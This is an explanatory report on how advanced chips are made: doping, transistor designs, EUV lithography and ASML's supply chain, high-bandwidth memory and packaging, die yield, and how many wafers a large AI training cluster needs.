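A silicon atom has four outer electrons and shares them with four neighbours. Phosphorus and arsenic atoms have five. When one of these atoms takes a silicon atom's place in the crystal, four of its electrons form bonds and the fifth is free to carry current. Silicon doped this way is called n-type, after the negative charge of the electrons.

Boron has only three outer electrons, so one bond is an electron short. An electron from a nearby bond can move into the gap, leaving a new gap behind. The moving gap, called a hole, behaves like a positive charge, so boron-doped silicon is called p-type.

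Where n-type and p-type silicon meet, electrons from the n-type side cross the boundary, or junction, and fill holes on the p-type side. This leaves positively charged phosphorus atoms on the n-type side and negatively charged boron atoms on the p-type side. These atoms can't move, and the electric field between them soon stops more electrons from crossing. A voltage in one direction overcomes this field and lets current through, while a voltage in the other direction strengthens the field and blocks current.

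In the type of transistor that conducts when its gate voltage is high, the source and drain are n-type and the silicon between them is p-type. This creates two junctions, each of which lets current through in only one direction. They face opposite ways, so without a gate voltage one of them always blocks current between the source and drain. A positive voltage on the gate draws electrons into a thin layer of silicon just beneath it. That layer then behaves like n-type silicon and connects the source to the drain. The complementary type swaps the dopants, and holes carry the current instead of electrons.

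### Dose, energy and concentration

Wafer makers dope a whole crystal at once, but a transistor needs different doping in regions a few nanometres apart. An ion implanter dopes these regions by firing dopant ions at the wafer. It ionises a gas containing the dopant, uses a magnet to select the dopant ions, accelerates them into a beam and sweeps the beam across the surface.

Operators control two quantities. The dose is the number of ions per square centimetre, which the machine counts by measuring the beam's electric current. The energy sets how deep the ions go. Dividing the dose by the depth gives the average concentration. Suppose the fab implants 10¹⁵ phosphorus ions per square centimetre and they all end up in the top 50 nm, which is 5 × 10⁻⁶ cm:

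10¹⁵ ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁶) = 2 × 10²⁰ atoms per cubic centimetre

Silicon contains 5 × 10²² atoms per cubic centimetre. After doping, roughly one atom in 250 is phosphorus, which is 400 million times the total proportion of foreign atoms allowed at 11N purity.

Real ions collide with atoms at random and stop at different depths, so their concentration roughly follows a bell curve. The peak concentration is the dose divided by the product of √(2π) and the standard deviation of the depth. With a standard deviation of 20 nm, the same dose gives a peak of about 2 × 10²⁰, so the simple division gave a reasonable estimate.

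The ions knock silicon atoms out of position, and many of the dopant atoms end up between the crystal's atoms, where they can't supply electrons or holes. The fab then anneals the wafer, typically heating it to around 1,000 °C. This restores the crystal's regular pattern and moves the dopants into it, which is called activating them. Heat also makes dopants spread, which would blur the junctions, so the hottest part may last a second or less.

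Doping is less predictable in small transistors. A lighter dose of 10¹³ atoms per square centimetre, spread over a depth of 200 nm, gives 5 × 10¹⁷ atoms per cubic centimetre. At that concentration, a cube of silicon 20 nm on a side holds four dopant atoms on average. By chance, one transistor would often get two and its neighbour six, and the two would switch at different voltages. This is one reason designers now leave the channel almost undoped and rely on the shape of the gate to control it.

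### From flat transistors to stacked sheets

For decades transistors were planar, with the channel lying flat in the wafer's surface and the gate on top. As channels became shorter, the drain's electric field reached further towards the source, and current leaked through silicon too deep for the gate to control. In a fin transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin upright ridge, and the gate wraps over three sides of it. Intel dates its first "3-D" transistor to 2011.

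In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate completely surrounds the channel, which consists of several horizontal sheets of silicon stacked one above another. TSMC began volume production of its first such process, N2, in 2025. Samsung claims to have started earlier, but SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* describes its early production as a single small bitcoin-mining chip made in low volume. According to Applied Materials, most AI processors still relied on FinFETs in April 2026.

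Applied also explains how a fab builds the new type:

1. The fab grows alternating thin layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on the wafer. The silicon will form the channels, and the silicon-germanium only holds them apart.
2. It etches through the stack to set each transistor's width and fills the trenches between transistors with oxide.
3. It etches again to set the length and to open cavities at both ends of the channels.
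4. It fills the cavities with new crystal to make the source and drain. This crystal already contains its dopant, boron in one type of transistor and phosphorus in the other, so the fab doesn't need to implant it.
5. It etches away the silicon-germanium without removing the silicon sheets. Here the etch has to work sideways, which would ruin an ordinary trench.
6. It smooths the sheets and surrounds each one with insulating layers and then with the metal gate, using atomic layer deposition for the metal.

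The gap between sheets can be as small as 10 nm, and the fab has to fit five materials into it. Building the transistors takes about 500 of the 2,000 steps.

The gate's better control lets the chip run at a lower voltage. Applied Materials estimates a reduction of about 0.15 volts, which cuts the power used in switching by about 30%. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.90 to 0.75 volts, for example, reduces it by 31%. Applied also claims that stacking the channels can fit up to 20% more logic into the same area with the same lithography. Applied supplies this market and the figures are its own, but they suggest that a government that restricted only lithography machines would leave chipmakers some room for progress, provided they had very good deposition and etching tools.

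### Why "2 nm" is a name

When node numbers still described real features, each generation's number was about 0.7 times the last, because shrinking both sides of a square to 70% halves its area. Companies kept reducing the numbers after the features stopped shrinking at that rate. Intel acknowledges that its node names have not referred to nanometres since 2021.

Node names are a poor guide to transistor density, as TSMC's next process shows. A16 stands for 16 angstroms, or 1.6 nm. If features shrank from 2 nm to 1.6 nm in both directions, 56% more transistors would fit into the same area. Design & Reuse's *TSMC Completes Development of 1.6nm A16 Process; Mass Production Set for Q4* (2026) gives a density gain of 8 to 10% over N2P, an improved version of N2. Most of what is new in A16 is how it delivers power. Export rules that use node names therefore have to define them by some physical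 measure, or a manufacturer could avoid a limit by renaming its process.

### Copper wiring and power from the back

Once the transistors are complete, the fab connects them with copper wires. Plasma is poor at etching copper, because copper doesn't readily form gases that pumps can remove, so the fab etches the insulator instead. According to New Electronics' *Applied Materials unveils chip wiring innovations*, each wiring layer starts as an insulating film, and the fab etches channels into it and fills them with copper. Before adding the copper, the fab lines the channels with a thin layer that stops copper atoms from escaping into the insulator. It then plates copper over the wafer from a copper sulphate solution and polishes off everything above the channels, as eWeek's *Inside Intel's Chip Creation and Innovation* describes.

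Liners take up a growing share of the space as wires narrow. In *Materials Engineering*, Chan and Chandrasekaran (2024), who work for Applied Materials, describe a liner 2 nm thick, a third thinner than before. In a channel 12 nm wide, for example, thinning the liner on each side from 3 nm to 2 nm would widen the copper from 6 nm to 8 nm. That alone would reduce the copper's resistance by a quarter, the largest reduction they claim for the new liner.

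Applied Materials expects AI processors now in development to have over 300 billion transistors and over 2,000 miles (3,200 km) of wire in more than 20 layers (*The Angstrom Era Explained*, 2026). The company estimates that wiring uses between a third and a half of a chip's power.

Thin signal wires have traditionally shared these layers with thicker wires that carry power. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the wafer. After finishing the front, the fab bonds the wafer face down to a second one for support, removes nearly all the silicon from the back and builds the power wires there. This leaves more room for signal wires and gives the current a shorter path with less resistance.

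Intel's 18A process already supplies power from the back of the chip, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC’s A16 node brings backside power to its Angstrom era chips*. TSMC's A16 process connects the power wires directly to each transistor's source and drain, a design that EEDesignIt's *TSMC Unveils 1.6nm Process Technology* describes as more complex than Intel's. Design & Reuse reports that A16 uses 15 to 20% less power than N2P at the same speed and that mass production will begin in the fourth quarter of 2026. Products are likely to follow in 2027 or 2028.

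### Why the machines are not enough

Chan and Chandrasekaran analysed a 3 nm phone processor that took about 1,900 steps to make. Only about 300 of them left material on the chip. In the rest, the fab patterned, cleaned, polished, measured or inspected the wafer. A competitor who takes the chip apart can study what the 300 steps produced but will learn much less about the other 1,600.

A list of all 1,900 steps would not be enough either, because each step has settings, such as gas flow, temperature, pressure and time, and the right settings depend on the other steps. Applied Materials notes that one step can affect another 20 steps later. For example, later etches that remove oxide elsewhere also remove some from the oxide-filled trenches made at the start of the process, so an engineer tuning those etches can damage a layer that passed inspection weeks earlier. Applied sells a machine that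 caps the trenches with a tougher material, but the fab then has to tune the capping step too.

Long production times slow this tuning. If a wafer takes 120 days, an engineer who waits for a finished chip before trying another change to an early step can test only three versions a year. In practice, engineers run experiments in parallel and test unfinished wafers, which is faster but takes more wafers and measuring equipment. An established foundry has more of both, so it learns faster than a newcomer. TSMC is bringing N2 into production at five fab sections within about a year, and Tom's Hardware suggests that defect data from each may help the others improve.

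TSMC reports that its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, or about 50,000 a year. The count is a poor measure of their value, and the company gave awards to only 3,858 of them. Still, it suggests that much of the process consists of small adjustments that no patent describes. TSMC also runs a dedicated programme to move processes between its own fabs, although it already owns the recipes and the machines.

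Equipment makers supply some of this knowledge. About 30% of Applied Materials' systems revenue comes from machines that carry out several consecutive steps in one vacuum chamber or set of chambers, and Applied makes sure those steps work together. With its single-step machines, the customer does most of that work. A chipmaker that loses access to foreign machines therefore also loses some of the expertise that comes with them.

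Learning a process can take years, even with help. Rapidus agreed in December 2022 to license IBM's 2 nm technology and sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, over the next two years. About 80 of them later returned to Japan to transfer the process and tune it for production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. If mass production starts in 2027 as planned, Rapidus will have needed more than four years, even with IBM's cooperation and no equipment embargo. A company that faced an embargo and had no help from the inventor would probably need longer, unless it could hire engineers who had already done the work elsewhere.

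## Lithography: printing the pattern with light

A lithography machine prints the pattern that determines where every later etch, implant and deposit goes. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Older machines can print some of the same patterns by splitting each one into several exposures, but this takes longer and spoils more chips.

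### From mask to wafer

ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the machine as a projector. Light shines through a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer, and a set of lenses shrinks the image and focuses it on the resist. In older machines the mask is a glass plate with a thin metal film that blocks light where the pattern is dark. The pattern on the mask is four times as large as the one on the wafer, which makes it easier to draw. Mask makers write the pattern with an electron beam and inspect the mask closely, because any flaw would appear in every field printed from it.

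One exposure covers a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, about the size of a large AI processor die. *Deep UV Photolithography*, a tutorial from the optics supplier Newport, describes "step-and-scan" machines, in which the mask and wafer move in sync past a narrow strip of light before the machine steps to the next field. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 fields, so a machine that prints 230 wafers an hour has less than a fifth of a second per field.

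Every layer has to line up with the ones beneath it. Before an exposure, the machine measures marks that earlier layers left on the wafer, works out how far the wafer has shifted, turned or stretched, and corrects for it. Engineers call the remaining error overlay. If a connection 12 nm wide lands 4 nm to one side of a wire of the same width, it loses a third of its contact and may touch the next wire. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the light also warms the optics by thousandths of a degree, which is enough to cause defects, so thousands of actuators keep adjusting them.

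### The Rayleigh relation

The Rayleigh relation gives the finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = *k*₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. It equals the refractive index of whatever lies between the optics and the wafer, multiplied by the sine of half the cone's angle. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the design of the mask and the angles at which light strikes it. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical lower limit for *k*₁.

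That limit comes from how the image forms. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light into separate beams, and finer lines send the beams further apart. Measured on the same scale as NA, neighbouring beams are λ/*p* apart, where *p* is the distance from one line to the next on the wafer. At least two beams have to reach the wafer, where they interfere and recreate the lines, because one beam would light the resist evenly. The optics accept beams up to 2NA apart, so the smallest possible *p* is λ/(2NA). A line takes up half of *p*, so the narrowest line is 0.25 · λ/NA wide.

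Factories work somewhat above the limit. The table uses a *k*₁ of 0.3 for each type of machine.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Calculation | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) with immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 | About 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 | About 12 nm |
| High NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 | About 7 nm |

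A "feature" here is one line in a row of lines and gaps of equal width, so the immersion machine can print a line every 86 nm.

"Immersion" means that water fills the space between the last lens and the wafer. ASML developed this method in 2003 and notes that NA could not exceed 1 without it, because air has a refractive index of about 1 and a sine is never larger than 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, so an NA of 1.35 is close to the limit.

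Chipmakers lower *k*₁ partly through optical proximity correction, in which mask designers distort the shapes on the mask, for example by enlarging the corners, so that the blurred image on the wafer matches the intended pattern. ASML's *Pushing k1 further* says chipmakers often combine this with adjustments to the illumination. With NA and *k*₁ both near their limits, only a shorter wavelength could bring another large improvement.

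EUV optics can still be given a larger NA, but the depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of NA. Going from 0.33 to 0.55 reduces that depth to 36% of its former value, so the fab needs a flatter wafer and thinner resist. Resists also can't yet print lines as fine as the optics can resolve. ASML (2026) reports in its first-quarter results that High NA can print logic lines at a spacing of 18 nm with its partners' resists. Each line is then 9 nm wide, which corresponds to a *k*₁ of about 0.37.

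### Splitting a layer into several exposures

Chipmakers needed features smaller than 43 nm well before they had EUV. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* describes how they used multiple patterning, which builds up one pattern with several masks and several passes through the lithography machine.

Suppose a layer needs a line every 43 nm, twice as dense as an immersion machine can print. The fab first prints every other line, 86 nm apart, and etches them into a hard film. It then adds new resist, uses a second mask to print the missing lines, also 86 nm apart, and etches again.

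Overlay now affects the spacing within a layer as well as the fit between layers. The lines and gaps in this example should each be 21.5 nm wide. If the second set of lines lands 4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.5 and 25.5 nm. Wires on either side of a narrow gap slow each other's signals, and a larger error could make them touch.

Another method avoids the second alignment. The fab prints one set of lines, coats them with a thin film and etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one. Repeating the process gives four walls per line, about 21 nm apart. The spacing depends on the film's thickness, which fabs can control precisely. But the method makes only long parallel lines, so the fab needs more masks to cut them into a circuit. It also relies heavily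 on deposition and etching machines. TSMC used multiple patterning to make its first 7 nm chips in 2018, without EUV.

The extra passes add many steps. ASML says its customers expect High NA to replace three standard EUV masks with one on some layers and to cut the process steps from 100 to 10. Those numbers are probably from a favourable case, since ASML sells the machine and three ordinary passes of about 20 steps each would take only 60. The comparison also implies that the finest layers already need multiple patterning with standard EUV.

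Each pass risks ruining more dies. If every pass ruined 0.5% of the dies, a chip with 20 fine layers would lose about 10% of its dies with one pass per layer and 33% with four. Extra passes also take up machine time. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) says ASML is planning an immersion machine that will expose 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needed four exposures, this machine would finish it on about 82 wafers an hour, while a current EUV machine could finish 230 with a single exposure. A fab without EUV would need nearly three of the new machines to match one EUV machine on such a layer, plus more etching and cleaning equipment.

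### Inside an EUV machine

Air and glass both absorb EUV light. An EUV machine works on the same principles as any other lithography machine (van Gerven, 2017), but its engineers had to apply them in completely different ways.

The light comes from droplets of molten tin. According to ASML's *Light & lasers*, a generator fires 50,000 of them a second, each about 25 microns across and travelling at 70 metres per second, which puts them 1.4 mm apart. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, which gives the next, much stronger pulse a larger target, as *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* explains. The second pulse turns the tin into a plasma at about 500,000 kelvin, according to ASML.

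The laser strips up to 13 electrons from the tin atoms, and the plasma emits a broad range of radiation, including EUV, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. A mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight collects the light and filters out some of the unwanted wavelengths. The light then enters the main part of the machine, where pumps maintain a vacuum.

From here on, mirrors replace lenses. A single surface reflects hardly any EUV light, so each mirror has more than 100 thin layers, usually alternating molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, roughly half the wavelength, so the reflections from all the pairs arrive in step and add up. The surface must also be extremely smooth. ASML says that if one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be 1 mm tall.

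The first mirrors shape the light into a strip and direct it onto the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing material covering the dark parts of the pattern. The reflected light carries the pattern to another set of mirrors, which shrink it and focus it on the wafer. Magnetic motors drive the stages that hold the mask and the wafer. The machine has two wafer stages so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another.

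### How little light reaches the wafer

Good EUV mirrors reflect about 70% of the light that strikes them. With eleven reflections between the plasma and the wafer, counting the mask, the share that arrives is:

0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02, or about 2%

Filters and stray gas further reduce the light that arrives. The amount is also very sensitive to mirror quality. If each mirror reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, less than 1% would arrive, which is less than half as much.

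The resist needs a certain dose of energy, so a dimmer image means a longer exposure. EUV also needs a high dose to prevent random defects. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of one at 193 nm, so the same dose contains one-fourteenth as many photons, and by chance some tiny openings receive too few to form. The fab can raise the dose to prevent this, but it then prints fewer wafers an hour.

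A brighter source helps with both problems. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2026, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that the company sees a clear path to 1,500 watts. ASML plans to hit the droplets 300,000 times a second, three times as often as today.

### Specialist suppliers and a long development

ASML depends on other companies for some of the most difficult parts. Zeiss, a German optics company, has supplied the optics for all of ASML's lithography systems since the late 1980s. Trumpf, a German maker of machine tools and lasers, supplies the carbon dioxide laser that hits the tin. Trumpf says its amplifier raises the laser beam from a few watts to 40 kilowatts, and that the newest version has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons. The light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. The German and American governments therefore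 have authority over parts that ASML could not easily replace, in addition to the Dutch government's authority over ASML itself.

A rival would have to match both ASML and these suppliers. Nikon and Canon make lithography machines but sell no EUV models, and Reuters' *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* finds that ASML has no commercial competitor in EUV.

Researchers in Japan projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. ASML delivered prototype machines to two research centres in 2006, but their light sources were far too weak for a factory. OPLI's *TRUMPF Laser Amplifier*, written while several kinds of light source were still competing, says profitable manufacturing would require 50,000 laser hits a second. As late as 2017, van Gerven described a machine that produced 40,000 droplets a second. Chipmakers began volume production with EUV in about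 2019, more than 30 years after the first images. Trumpf, Zeiss and a Fraunhofer research institute won the German Future Prize in 2020 for making the technology ready for industry, according to World of Photonics' *EUV technology on a steep growth curve*.

A newcomer could be faster, because it already knows which light source worked and can study ASML's patents and hire experienced engineers. Chinese teams working on EUV have these advantages. They would still need mirrors and lasers of comparable quality, and they can't buy them from Zeiss or Trumpf.

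Even established companies need years to bring a new generation of lithography into production. ASML shipped the first High NA machine in 2023, the first high-volume logic product followed in 2026, and TSMC plans to start using the technology in 2030.

### Throughput, price and High NA adoption

ASML's current standard EUV machine, the NXE:3800E, prints 230 wafers an hour, recently up from 220. Its successor, which Tom's Hardware expects in early 2027, will print 260, and ASML expects to reach 330 by 2031.

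Reuters puts the price of a standard EUV machine at about $200 million and a High NA machine at $400 million. The standard price looks low for recent sales. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million ($270 million) each. Even if one of the 17 was a High NA machine, the others would average about $260 million.

In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using High NA for some of its Panther Lake laptop processors. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel uses High NA for certain layers that it can also print with standard EUV, and the two machines give matching yields. This is good evidence that the new machine is reliable enough for a factory, but Intel has not yet used it for a product that standard EUV could not make.

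Even so, use of High NA machines is growing quickly. ASML (2025) reported that customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on them by October 2025. Intel alone had run more than a million by September 2026, according to Reuters. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to begin production with High NA in 2028. Micron has ordered machines but has not set a date.

TSMC was slower to commit. In April 2026 it considered the machines too expensive for profitable mass production, as IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026) reports. By September it had agreed to use them from 2030.

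The size of AI processors may be one reason for the delay. High NA optics shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so today's 6-inch masks cover only half the usual field, about 430 square millimetres. A larger die needs two exposures joined precisely at the seam, a process called stitching. Memory dies are much smaller, which ASML's chief executive told Reuters makes adoption easier for memory companies. ASML and TSMC (2026) want to avoid stitching by using 12-inch masks, which they hope to have ready for production by 2033. On these plans, TSMC's AI processors will not depend on High NA before 2030, though the memory beside them might use it from 2028.

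### Size, scarcity and servicing

An EUV machine is hard to move or install in secret because its laser alone weighs more than 20 tons. The machines are also few enough that a government with access to ASML's delivery records could list every buyer. ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. A company that ASML turned away would have little chance of finding a spare machine elsewhere. According to ASML (2026), planned output for 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet demand, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

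Owners also depend on ASML's support after delivery. Tin from the plasma gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, droplet generators wear out, and the optics and lasers need precise adjustment. According to Tom's Hardware, the High NA machines now in use are available almost 90% of the time, which means each is out of action for more than a month a year even with that support.

Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28% of ASML's sales. Repairs account for only part of that, because the figure includes optional upgrades. But upgrades are also a means of control over customers. ASML says many of them are mostly software and raise output immediately, so a customer cut off from them would fall behind others with the same machines.

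Refusing to sell a chipmaker new machines limits its future capacity, but withdrawing service threatens its current production. The effect would probably be gradual, because owners could store spare parts, take some machines apart to keep others running, and train their own staff for routine work. DUV machines would probably last longer than EUV machines without ASML's help, because they have no tin plasma and more engineers outside the company know how to maintain them. This matters most for China, where a service ban would apply only to DUV machines because export restrictions have kept chipmakers from buying EUV ones.

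## Memory, packaging and the silicon in a training cluster

A processor die can do the arithmetic of training, but it can store only a tiny part of a model, so manufacturers place stacks of memory beside it in the same package. The memory takes several times as many wafers as the processors, but a cluster of 100,000 accelerators still contains only a few tonnes of silicon.

### Why arithmetic outruns memory

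Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 50 MB of shared cache on its die (Nvidia, 2022), enough for 25 million parameters at two bytes each. Training also requires storing the direction in which to adjust each parameter and running averages of past adjustments, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter. Training a model with a trillion parameters therefore takes about 16 terabytes of memory. Nearly all of this data has to be kept in separate memory chips, and the processor fetches it piece by piece.

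Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use the "roofline" model to show when this slows a processor down:

attainable speed = the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*

A processor can do at most *P* operations per second, and its memory can supply at most *B* bytes per second. If the processor does fewer than *P*/*B* operations for each byte it fetches, memory bandwidth limits its speed. Nvidia's B200 can do about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and fetch 8 trillion bytes per second, so it needs to do at least 281 operations per byte to run at full speed.

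To process one token, the processor multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a total. That is two operations for each two-byte parameter, or one per byte. If the B200 fetched every parameter again for each token, it would run at less than 0.4% of its peak. Training software avoids this by sending thousands of tokens through the same parameters together, which keeps the large multiplications well above 281 operations per byte. Other steps, such as rescaling results between layers, do only a few operations per byte, so a faster processor would hardly speed them up.

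Engineers call this problem the memory wall. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) estimates that peak computing speed rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while the bandwidth of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose only 100-fold. Patel and Singh's figures imply that the gap widened between Nvidia's A100 (2020), which needed 156 operations per byte, and the H100, which needed 296, then narrowed slightly with the newer B200. Nvidia has recently stopped the gap from growing by adding more and faster memory, so its progress now depends on memory makers as well as TSMC.

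Ordinary memory would be far too slow for the GPUs. Nvidia's GB200 module combines two GPUs with a general-purpose processor. The processor uses a type of memory also found in laptops, for which Nvidia lists a bandwidth of up to 512 gigabytes a second. For the HBM beside the GPUs, it lists 16 terabytes a second, about 31 times as much.

### Stacking the memory

HBM is fast mainly because it has many connections. An ordinary memory module has 64 data wires, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, has 1,024. According to Siemens (2026), each wire typically carries 9.2 to 9.8 gigabits a second, which gives about 1.2 terabytes a second per stack.

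The memory maker thins its DRAM dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which passes signals in and out of the stack. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias run through the dies and connect them, so data travels a fraction of a millimetre between layers instead of several centimetres across a circuit board. A stack of twelve dies holds 36 GB in the area of a single die.

The next generation, HBM4, doubles the number of data connections. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, specifies up to 8 gigabits a second on each, according to its announcement on Business Wire:

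2,048 × 8 gigabits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2,048 gigabytes, or about 2 terabytes, a second

The HBM4 standard allows stacks of up to 16 dies, as Flaherty reports in *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost*. A stack of 16 of the largest dies, at 32 gigabits each, would hold 64 GB.

Nvidia's new Rubin accelerator has 288 GB of HBM4 in 12-high stacks, with a total bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. If each stack holds 36 GB, there are eight, and each supplies 2.75 terabytes a second. That is about a third more than the speed in JEDEC's announcement, so a memory maker whose HBM4 only met the standard could not supply Rubin.

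### Joining memory and processor

Eight HBM3E stacks have 8,192 data connections, too many for the coarse wiring of a circuit board. TSMC solves this with CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC makes an interposer, a thin base with fine copper wiring, and bonds the processor dies and HBM stacks to it side by side so that the wiring can carry data between them. It then forms solder bumps on the underside, cuts the interposers apart and bonds each one to a package substrate, as WikiChip describes.

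TSMC's *CoWoS* lists three kinds of interposer. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon of up to about 2,700 mm². This is larger than one lithography exposure, so the foundry stitches several together. Stitching these wires is easier than stitching transistors because the wires are much coarser. CoWoS-R uses polymer and copper instead of silicon, but its lines can be no finer than 2 microns. CoWoS-L puts small silicon bridges inside a polymer base, so the foundry needs very fine wiring only where two dies exchange a lot of data.

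Interposers are growing because HBM has to sit right beside the processor. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a layout with two stacks along each long edge of a processor die, so the length of those edges limits how much memory a designer can add. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips* reports plans for a 4,719 mm² interposer in 2026 that would hold up to 12 stacks and need a substrate 100 mm on each side.

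The substrate is a laminated board that spreads the package's tiny connections to the wider spacing of a circuit board. It expands more than silicon when it warms up, which strains the joints. TSMC says the flexible layers in CoWoS-R absorb part of this strain.

Manufacturers test dies and stacks before they assemble them, because one bad part can waste all the others. Assembly can also cause failures. If a package had two processor dies and eight stacks, and the foundry attached each one successfully 99% of the time, nearly one package in ten would fail. Manufacturers test the finished packages again, at working speed and temperature.

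### The largest die one exposure can print

A die normally has to fit inside the 26 by 33 mm field of a single exposure, which limits its area to 858 mm². Nvidia came close to this limit years ago. The A100's die measures 826 mm² and the H100's 814 mm².

Packaging can join dies into a processor larger than the maximum size of a single die. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators contain two dies, each close to that maximum, and Nvidia says the link between them carries 10 terabytes a second. That is more than the 8 terabytes a second the memory supplies, and software can treat the two dies as a single processor.

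Cerebras, an American chip designer, avoids the limit by not cutting the wafer into dies. Its processor covers 46,225 mm², according to Patel and Singh, and keeps data in fast memory built among the processing units instead of in HBM. This memory takes up so much processor silicon that the whole device holds only 44 GB, slightly more than one 12-high stack of HBM3E. Larger models need an external memory system.

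### Defects and yield

A speck of dust or a badly formed wire can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. Suppose defects fall at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, on dies with an area of *A*. Each die then has *A* × *D* defects on average. Divide the die into *n* tiny patches, each with a chance of *AD*/*n* of containing a defect. The chance that every patch is clean is (1 − *AD*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches the Poisson yield as *n* grows:

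*Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

For an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die and 0.1 defects per cm², *Y* is exp(−0.8), or 45%. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 88 such dies, but only about 64 whole ones fit within its round edge. About 29 of those will have no defects.

| Defects per cm² | Flawless 800 mm² dies | Flawless dies per wafer | Wafers needed for 200,000 flawless dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 43 | 4,700 |
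| 0.1 | 45% | 29 | 7,000 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13 | 15,500 |
| 0.5 | 2% | About 1 | 170,000 |

A foundry with five times as many defects needs about 24 times as many wafers to make the same number of flawless dies. A newcomer could therefore have all the right machines and still make very few large AI processors. It would do better with small dies, since 61% of 100 mm² dies would be flawless at 0.5 defects per cm², but the designer would then have to connect many more of them.

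Using two dies instead of one large one also improves yield. Even if a lithography machine could print 1,600 mm² dies, only 20% of them would be flawless at 0.1 defects per cm². A manufacturer that makes 800 mm² dies, tests them and pairs the good ones needs less than half as much silicon per working device.

Defects tend to cluster. For the same average density, clustering puts several defects on some dies and leaves more dies with none, so the Poisson formula usually underestimates the yield of large dies.

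Makers also sell dies with faulty parts switched off. The H100's full design has 144 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, but Nvidia sells it with 132 or 114 of them switched on. The H100 also uses 50 of the 60 MB of cache and five of the six possible HBM stacks. Spheron, a GPU rental company, says Nvidia sorts the dies and can sell one with fewer than 132 reliable units as the slower, 114-unit version.

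If half of all defects fell in parts that Nvidia could switch off, only the other half would ruin a die. The share of usable dies would then rise from 45% to 67%, or 43 dies per wafer.

### The silicon in 100,000 accelerators

The following calculation estimates how many processor wafers a large training cluster needs and what they weigh. It counts only flawless dies.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
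|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Processor dies in each | 2 | As in Blackwell and Rubin |
| Area of each die | 800 mm² | Assumed |
| Defects per cm² | 0.1 | Assumed |
| Flawless dies per wafer | 29 | Calculated with the Poisson formula |
| Wafers | About 7,000 | 200,000 ÷ 29 |
| Weight of a wafer | 128 g | 300 mm across and 0.775 mm thick |
| Total weight | About 0.9 tonnes | 7,000 × 128 g |

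The wafers together weigh 0.9 tonnes, a little more than three of the 270 kg crystals that wafer makers grow. That is about 0.003% of the 33,500 tonnes of polysilicon that the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast chipmaking would use in 2025.

According to AnandTech, Nvidia describes Blackwell's dies only as "reticle-sized", so their exact area is uncertain. If each die filled the whole 858 mm² reticle field, the cluster would need about 8,000 wafers. The wafer estimate depends more on the defect density, which foundries rarely publish. If Nvidia could use 43 dies per wafer by switching off faulty parts, about 4,700 wafers would be enough.

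Blackwell Ultra, the later version of Blackwell, has eight memory stacks, each with twelve DRAM dies and a base die. That makes 104 dies per accelerator, or 10.4 million for the cluster. If each die measures 120 mm², about 530 fit on a wafer. If 70% of them survive testing and stacking, the memory would take about 28,000 wafers, four times as many as the processors. A 2,700 mm² silicon interposer for each accelerator would add roughly 8,000 wafers, but a design with small bridges would need far fewer.

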